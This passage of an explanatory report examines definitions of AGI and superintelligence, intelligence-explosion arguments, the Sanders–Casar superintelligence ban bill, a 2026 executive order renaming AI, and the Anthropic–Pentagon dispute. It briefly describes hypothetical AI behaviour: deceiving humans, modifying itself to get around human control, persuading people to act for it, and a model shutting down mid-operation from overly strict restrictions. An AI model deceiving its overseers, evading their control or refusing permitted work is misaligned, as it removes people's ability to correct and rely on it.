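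The other choice is whether to judge a system by its average ability or its weakest one. The table shows roughly how the frontier models of late 2026 rate under each combination.

| Compared with | Average ability | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Ahead | Behind, because they do not keep learning |
| The best expert in each field | Ahead in some fields, behind in others | Behind |
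| The best organisation in each field | Behind, except perhaps in parts of mathematics | Far behind |

The strongest AI models of 2026 have probably reached AGI if the term means roughly matching ordinary people on most cognitive tasks, but not if it requires every important ability to reach the human level. Their clearest gap is continual learning. Both definitions are reasonable, so a claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived is not very informative unless it is clear which definition is meant.

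The models are not superintelligent by any of these standards. They are superhuman at some kinds of mathematics, but superintelligence requires breadth. Calling them "partly superintelligent" would be less clear, because the same label would fit Stockfish. Unlike Stockfish, the models are also at least moderately good at most other cognitive work. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, can write a covering letter as well as a proof.

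### Whether 10,000 agents amount to a collective superintelligence

The agents that solved Navier–Stokes might together be more capable than any one of them. To count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, they would have to far outperform every existing system across many fields. OpenAI's account allows a partial test of this.

OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. It assigned some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On average, each of the 10,000 agents sent about three messages an hour over 88 hours. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for the whole effort, including other problems, would have cost $15 million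 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

People made several of the strategic decisions. They chose the problems and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a group of nearly 100 had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the winning group. On the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues, the arrangement is closest to level 4, where the AI leads and people guide it.

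Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so human guidance would not disqualify the agents, but they fail on breadth. OpenAI had them work on all the open prize problems and some others, and reported solving two problems in this effort, both about fluids. That is a remarkable result in one field, but it does not show that the same group could outperform the best company at designing an aircraft or the best ministry at preparing a budget.

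It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI did not report what a single agent, or a hundred, would have achieved on Navier–Stokes with the same model. Genewein and colleagues write that today's groups of agents often gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation, and that researchers do not yet know how much a group of near-identical models can gain from cooperating.

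Genewein and colleagues' stricter test compares a system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. The agents may come close to passing it on Navier–Stokes, since mathematicians had failed for 90 years, though never with that many people. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work, compared with 200,000 years for 20,000 experts working for a decade. But a superintelligence must pass this test reliably in virtually every field, so passing it on one problem would not show that a system is superintelligent.

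### Why human-level AI might be a brief stage

Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, implies that human-level AI would not stay at human level for long. People can also copy software and speed it up, which supports the same conclusion.

Training a human expert takes more than twenty years, and the next expert has to start from the beginning. A copy of an AI system has all the original's knowledge at once, including whatever is in its memory. Copies can also share what they learn, and they run faster on better hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly the computing power for this is growing:

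- Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year.
- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year.

Multiplied together, these give a factor of 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. For every copy of a model that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given system would fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, the $6.5 million Navier–Stokes run would cost about $1,600 after six years.

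Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence. The argument's weak point is that copies share the same faults. People in a crowd can correct each other's errors because they make different ones. When GPT-6.2 Astra had four attempts at each question in *Humanity's First Exam* instead of one, the chance of at least one right answer rose only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent. Different models often fail on the same questions too. On one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models were wrong. More copies would help most where they can divide up the work or check an answer independently, as they can with a proof in Lean.

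Self-improvement could remove these faults. AI systems might write better code for their successors, produce better training data or find better ways to divide up work. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether research speeds up faster than further improvements get harder. In a simple model, suppose that AI does all AI research, that doubling its capability doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes a year. Later doublings need more work, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

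| Work needed for each doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the previous one | 9 months | 7 months | Explosion: endless doublings within four years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 18 months | 27 months | Progress slows down |

The top row is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising until the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so real growth of this kind levels off at some limit. The dispute is over whether that limit is just above human ability or far beyond it. Nobody has measured how quickly the work per doubling increases for AI research, so we cannot tell from the model which row applies.

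### Bottlenecks

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and the remaining 20 per cent took as long as before, research would be only five times faster. Automation appears similarly uneven in OpenAI's figures, where its agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing some of the essential software. Even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for large experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips. These delays make an explosion within weeks implausible. They are weaker evidence against one that takes several years, because research at five times the current speed would still complete a decade of work in two years.

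Data could be another limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade, and training models repeatedly on their own output can make them worse. AlphaZero shows a way around this. Its self-play worked because the rules of chess determine who has won, which gave it a reliable signal to learn from. Lean provides a similar signal by checking mathematical proofs.

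Most work cannot be checked quickly and reliably, and this may be the most serious bottleneck. Nobody can quickly tell whether an executive's decision was wise, and judging work gets harder once it is better than any human's. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall if good tests do not keep pace. This would fit the evidence from 2026, when AI results were superhuman in mathematics but disappointing in business decisions. The researchers suggest that AI could help design and run the tests, but how to do this safely across all fields is an open problem.

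They list other possible obstacles. The need for money, energy and chips might grow faster than the economy can supply them, unless AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion. Neural networks might not be enough for AGI. Models trained on human concepts might be poor at inventing new ones, and the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't rule this out, because people had posed the question.

People could also decide to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026, as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Competition between companies and countries makes this harder, because whoever slows down alone may fall behind.

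How long human-level AI lasts as a stage also depends on how its start is defined. If a system becomes an AGI once its average ability matches a typical adult's, the stage has probably begun and could last for years, because weaknesses such as the lack of continual learning still have to be fixed. If even its weakest ability must reach the human level, the stage begins later and is likely to be shorter. By the time such a system can learn on the job as well as a person, it will probably be far better than any human at mathematics and programming, and already much of the way to superintelligence.

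## Two American legal definitions of September 2026: a ban and a renaming

In September 2026, American politicians gave "superintelligence" two very different legal meanings within a week. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition in most fields or could destroy humanity. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all AI, including spam filters.

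### What the bill would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it met either of two tests, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, summarises from the bill's text:

- It beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
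- It is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Disempowerment need not involve killing anyone. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar's first announcement of the bill in early September, gives the example of overthrowing or undermining the US government. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could be dissolved.

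The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). That article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) name these among the six:

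- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- hacking into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping people design weapons that they could not have designed alone
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

A separate part of the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

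Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). It will lapse if it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.

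### How high the ability test sets the bar

The bill's first test only requires a system to exceed humans in most fields, so it is easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, which requires an intellect to greatly exceed them in virtually all fields. In Sotos's diagram of twenty fields, a machine slightly ahead of humans in eleven would pass, even if it performed very badly in the other nine.

The summary from early September set an even lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A machine that matches people across a broad range of tasks is more or less an AGI, so this wording would have banned human-level AI as well as superintelligence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman,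 said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Reports of the text introduced on 23 September mention only systems that exceed humans.

Even with that wording, much depends on which humans the test refers to. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that no model on the market is close to meeting the definition, since the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. But a system can exceed people in most fields and still fail at some of an intern's tasks. The frontier models of late 2026 are on average ahead of an ordinary adult, though behind the best experts in many fields. If a court took "human" to mean an ordinary person, some of these models might already be illegal under the bill.

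### Ability without danger, and danger without ability

Ganglani calls the first test a capability bar and the second a risk bar, and points out that a system could meet the second without meeting the first, giving the example of a narrow model that can design a pathogen. This example is doubtful, because the second test requires a system to both plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If the model only designs the pathogen, somebody else has to make and release it. A clearer example would be a hacking system that could plan and carry out a crippling attack on power and water supplies worldwide but couldn't write a competent letter.

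Conversely, a superintelligence that only answers questions would meet the first test because it would exceed humans in nearly every field, and the bill would ban it whether or not it met the second. It could not carry anything out by itself, but it might talk people into acting for it, so whether it met the second test would depend on how persuasive it was and how careful its users were.

The danger test is also hard to apply to a model in isolation. As Sotos argued, the harm an intellect can do depends on the equipment it controls. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but able to do great damage once its owners connect it to the internet. It is unclear whether the "capabilities" in the test include such access. If so, a developer could commit a serious crime by changing a network setting, but otherwise a mediocre system in charge of very dangerous equipment might escape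 the ban.

Neither test includes autonomy, though it is central to Sanders's argument for the bill. Sanders told Cappelletti that people should not want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". A system would presumably need a good deal of autonomy to destroy humanity, but it can exceed humans in most fields with hardly any.

### Two definitions from 2025

Senators had already tried to define superintelligence a year earlier, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Its sponsors, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, did not propose a ban. They wanted the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. Under their definition, an artificial superintelligence has all of the following characteristics, or someone could easily modify it to have them:

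- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might get around human control, with grave risks to humanity.

The second condition is close to the ability test in the Sanders–Casar bill, but Hawley and Blumenthal require a machine to meet all their conditions, while Sanders and Casar require only one. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything but could not modify itself would therefore be a superintelligence only under the Sanders–Casar definition. It is less clear whether a machine that only answers questions meets the 2025 definition. It lacks the autonomy, but it may count as easy to modify, because developers can often turn a model into an agent by giving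 it tools and a goal.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, used a much stricter definition, describing superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories, who included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. They wanted the ban because of the danger, but did not include danger in the definition.

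| Definition | Ability | Breadth | Must it be autonomous? | Must it be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds humans | Virtually all fields | No | No |
| Statement, 2025 | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Matches or exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar, first test | Exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks | No | No |
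| Sanders–Casar, second test | Enough to plan and carry out a catastrophe | Not specified | In practice, probably | Yes |

Of these texts, the statement best fits the usual meaning of "superintelligence". It was also the easiest to write, because nobody has to enforce it. A law that applied only once a machine was significantly better than everyone at essentially everything might come too late to stop it, so lawmakers have good reason to draw the line earlier. They would be clearer if they said they were banning something short of superintelligence.

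### Whether anyone could enforce the ban

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the ability test looks vulnerable to this objection. Whether a machine exceeds humans in "most" domains depends on how one divides up cognition, which researchers disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten abilities and Burnell and colleagues use ten partly different ones, so a machine could exceed humans in six abilities on one list but only four on the other. Ganglani complains that the bill would jail researchers for building something that nobody can yet define. A poorly drawn definition would either outlaw ordinary research or catch nothing until it was too late.

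Supporters of a ban can reply that the precursors are easier to test than superintelligence. Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a secured computer network. They can compare people's progress on a weapon design with and without the model's help. For AI research, OpenAI already estimates the share of its research tasks that agents complete unaided.

These tests produce measurements, but a criminal law also needs a threshold, because several of the traits come in degrees. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans, and automated searches for better training settings are, as Ganglani notes, a weak form of self-improvement. The bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" also lacks a threshold, so someone would have to decide whether doubling the rate of improvement is enough. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast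 as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

In Reason, Del Schlangen makes the more damaging argument that the bill would outlaw models the leading laboratories already have. The bill also bans any system that can "automate" AI research, with no adverb to qualify the verb. The sponsors themselves wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had one of the banned traits could be guilty without meaning to build a banned system.

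Ganglani's claim that no current model is a superintelligence under the bill can still be true, because a model can have a precursor trait without meeting either main test. Supporters may not mind, since a ban on precursors is meant to stop work before superintelligence exists. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A ban on every model that can hack or speed up AI research would cover many more current products than the bill's title suggests.

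One remedy is for Congress or the new department to set exact thresholds. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons named certain models, and also covered semi-automatic rifles that accepted a detachable magazine and had at least two listed features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. Anyone could check a rifle against the list, but manufacturers removed some features and kept selling otherwise similar rifles. An AI developer could likewise train a model to score just below a threshold.

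The limit of 10^25 operations is already exact, but it will weaken with time. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, in two years developers could match a model at today's limit with a ninth of the operations, about 1.1 × 10^24, and the pause would not apply to the new model. The department would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more companies under the pause.

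So precursors can resolve the objection about vagueness if somebody sets the pass marks and regularly updates them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

### What Executive Order 14434 changed

Trump took up the word as a new name for AI, not as part of a ban. Speaking at the United Nations on 22 September, he promised to call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". He then asked followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first got 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era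 of Super Intelligence*.

The order applies the name Super Intelligence (SI) to everything that an earlier law in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines as artificial intelligence. It adds no new test of what a machine can do. The law's definition covers any "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, these systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

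The definition does not compare the system with a human. A program whose predictions are nearly always wrong still makes predictions, so it qualifies. Even a thermostat meets the first sentence, because it decides when to switch on the heating to reach a temperature that a person chose. But it does not build a model of anything, so it counts as AI only if the second sentence describes how AI usually works rather than adding a requirement.

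The law firm Wiley Rein explains the order's effects in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Agencies, including the Pentagon, must use the new name, to the "maximum extent permitted by law", in official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and the law covers the same technologies as before, so companies must still follow the same federal rules on AI.

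The legal position could still change. Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI, including possible changes to the definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, Newsweek, 6 December 2026) gives only the existing definition.

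A new definition could matter more than the new name. If Congress gave SI the same scope as AI, lawyers would have to update many documents, but little else would change. If Congress instead limited the definition to frontier models, the official term would be closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, but laws written for AI in general would no longer cover simpler software. Wiley Rein says a change could affect several laws, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, and the authority for federal work on AI standards. The firm also warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws, international industry standards and companies' compliance programmes, which all refer to AI.

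### The White House's reasons

The order, which Giella quotes, says today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. It says frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence because they amplify human ingenuity in science, medicine and nearly every other field. A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy used that name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

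The best systems now do things that few people expected in 1955, or even in 2020. That is a reason to rename frontier systems, but the order renames everything in the statutory definition. Trump's complaint about "artificial" is weaker. The word sometimes means fake, as with artificial flowers, but AI researchers generally use it as in "artificial light", which is real light.

Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, offered Giella a better defence, saying that the name acknowledges the direction in which the technology is already moving. But he also defined superintelligence in the usual way. If the government uses the word for every system on the way to meeting that definition, people will need another word for the systems that meet it.

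### California, Congress and the agencies

On 30 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". The two orders take opposite positions but do not conflict legally, because Trump's applies to the federal executive branch and Newsom's to California's agencies. A company that deals with both governments may have to describe the same product in two ways.

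Congress does not have to adopt the new name either. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed in early December that it would not, except when referring to a frontier model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or comes close to it. This would reserve the name for very capable systems, including some that are not yet superintelligent.

On 8 October, Trump declared that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" is "THE ENEMY", although the White House itself was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which cites Axios.

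Two months later, Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that both terms still appeared at some of the largest agencies. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, describes it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects that its Office of Science listed have "AI" in their names, such as Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization. Some of these uses may not break the order, which doesn't apply to earlier documents and grants, and some project names may predate it. The mix still confuses readers who don't know that the two terms mean the same thing.

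### A spam filter and a frontier model under both definitions

A spam filter shows how little a system needs to do to count as Super Intelligence. Suppose half of the 10,000 messages a company receives are junk, and the word "winner" appears in 4 per cent of the junk but only 0.1 per cent of the rest. The word appears in 200 junk messages and 5 legitimate ones, so the chance that a new message containing it is junk is 200 out of 205, or about 98 per cent. A simple filter estimates these percentages from old messages, combines the evidence from many words, and moves a message to the junk folder if the result is above a limit.

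The junk-mail filter meets the statutory definition because people set its objective, it predicts whether a message is junk, and its decision changes what appears in an inbox. Its table of word frequencies is a model, although a very simple one. Since September 2026, the filter has therefore counted as Super Intelligence when a federal agency buys it.

The Sanders–Casar bill gives a different result. The filter is better than a person only at sorting mail quickly, and it cannot plan. The only doubt comes from the precursor list, because a filter that updates its frequencies whenever a user marks a message as junk is literally modifying how it functions. A court would probably decide that this could not "lead to" superintelligence, but it would have to work that out from the phrase itself.

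| System | Superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill | Precursor trait under the bill | Super Intelligence under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No, on any sensible reading | Yes |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Arguable: it depends on which humans are the standard | Yes, by the sponsors' account of today's models | Yes |
| Machine far better than the best humans in virtually all fields | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |

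The order classifies all three systems the same way, so a buyer who learns that a product is Super Intelligence learns nothing about how capable it is. The bill does distinguish between them, though its dividing line is disputable.

In writing, capital letters and a space distinguish Trump's term from the older one, but many writers leave them out. Newsweek's headline refers to a "superintelligence rebrand", and Giella's article covers both a White House competition that encourages children to explore "super intelligence" and Sanders's demand that Congress ban superintelligence. The two terms sound the same in speech, so it is unclear which one Trump meant when he said at the United Nations that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins", and claimed a large lead over China. He was describing either a competition in AI generally, between existing products and companies, or a race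 to build superintelligence in the older sense, a machine that no country is known to have.

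## The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office: the word applied to military technology

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office supplies AI software to the US armed forces, and the software stayed the same. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office introduced a logo and a new web address, SI.mil, and existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner".

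The new name follows from Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) for everything the law calls artificial intelligence. *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the Navy had ordered the same change in October. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority in every domain. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Trump and his staff had also suggested the term would commit the government to developing the technology quickly enough to counter its adversaries.

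These reasons support adopting AI quickly, but they don't show that the software outperforms the best humans. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term "more aspirational than accurate". Vincent adds that it marks no technological milestone. Croxton (2026) writes in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump took over "an existing term of art".

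"Aspirational" fits Stanley's statement, which describes what the Pentagon wants to achieve. But Giella reports that on 4 December Trump called SI "a much more accurate term" than artificial intelligence, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." That is a claim about what these systems can do now, so it can be checked against their current abilities.

### Four military systems on three scales

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI software for running operations. Palantir built it to combine intelligence from many sources so commanders can follow a battle and direct their forces. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, is a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial AI models to draft documents and look things up. Phalanx is an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles.

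The table's last row covers drones for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026. The row is an estimate because the command does not exist yet and would use many types of drone.

| System | Competence | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Handles more data than a human staff could in the same time, but people still have to judge what the data mean | Several related military tasks | Low: it sorts and suggests, and officers decide |
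| GenAI.mil | As good as an expert at some tasks, unreliable at others | Very wide: most kinds of office work | Low: it mostly waits for a request |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Far above any human gunner | One task | High: it selects targets and fires |
| Drones for the Autonomous Warfare Command | Probably modest for each drone | Narrow: moving, searching, carrying, attacking | From remote control to selecting targets alone |

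None of the four is superintelligent. GenAI.mil comes closest because it gives access to general-purpose models, but it has little autonomy and its models are still worse than experts in many fields. Phalanx has the most autonomy and the narrowest abilities. Ranking the four by intelligence would put GenAI.mil first and Phalanx last, which is roughly the reverse of ranking them by danger.

The plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command also show that its drones don't depend much on great intelligence. Its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Winning the cost exchange means forcing an enemy to spend more on defence than the attack costs. Suppose a drone costs $30,000 and the missile that stops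 it costs $3 million. If an attacker sends 100 drones and the defender stops 99 of them with one missile each, the defender spends $297 million to stop drones worth just under $3 million, and one drone still gets through. A drone can therefore fly much worse than a human pilot would and still be worth buying.

Hegseth made the same argument by naming the project to create the command after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army in expensive armour. Longbows were cheap, and they were effective without being intelligent.

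The command is meant to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation. The Pentagon planned to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services will also set up its own component of the command.

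### Why a gun from 1980 counts as Super Intelligence

Nothing in the executive order's definition excludes Phalanx. The order borrows the legal definition of artificial intelligence, whose first sentence sets conditions that the gun meets one by one:

- **A machine with objectives that people define.** Engineers wrote the criteria for a threat, and the ship's officers switch on automatic mode so that the gun will destroy whatever meets them.
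- **Predictions, recommendations or decisions.** One of the three is enough. Phalanx predicts where the missile will be when the rounds arrive, and it decides whether to fire.
- **Influence on a real or virtual environment.** The rounds destroy the missile.

A second sentence in the law describes how such systems perceive their surroundings, build models and work out options. If this is an extra requirement, Phalanx probably still meets it. It takes input from machines (its radars) and from people (the operator's speed limits). It turns radar echoes into a track, a simple model of where an object is going, and uses the track to work out where to aim. Whether it works out "options" is less clear, because it calculates only one aiming point at a time, though it does choose between firing and holding fire.

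On a plain reading of the definition, Phalanx became Super Intelligence in September 2026, though the gun had not changed. Under the British definition of 2011, it was too simple even to be autonomous. Congress was surely not thinking of a gun from 1980 when it wrote its definition, and a court might take that into account. The practical effect is also small, because the order requires agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence", and a Navy manual that calls Phalanx "automatic" can stay as it is.

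### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

General-purpose models and autonomous weapons have mostly developed separately. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether the military could combine them.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The second exclusion mattered because Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Without the exclusion, Pentagon officials would have decided whether Claude could control such a weapon.

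Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He objected that frontier models were not reliable enough. A model that chose correctly 99 per cent of the time would still make ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and without a person checking, each mistake could be an attack on the wrong target. He also objected that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

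The Pentagon's case was mainly about who decides. In a speech on military AI, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also worried about reliability, but for a different reason than Amodei. Hegseth feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation and cause it to fail.

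According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They declared it a supply-chain risk (a supplier whose products might compromise government systems), told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. He also saw a contradiction between the Pentagon's threat to declare Anthropic a security risk and its threat to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, since the second implied that Claude was essential to national security.

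The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September from all the software they used for weapons and control systems. This does not show that Claude was controlling weapons, because engineers also use such models to write and check code.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking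 that the company would sabotage its model. In her order, she called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. At the hearing in May, two of its three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas said that models change so fast that the AI of three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He argued that examining the current version of Claude could not settle what a later one might do.

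On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Katsas's opinion accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court had already been reluctant to interfere in an earlier order, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

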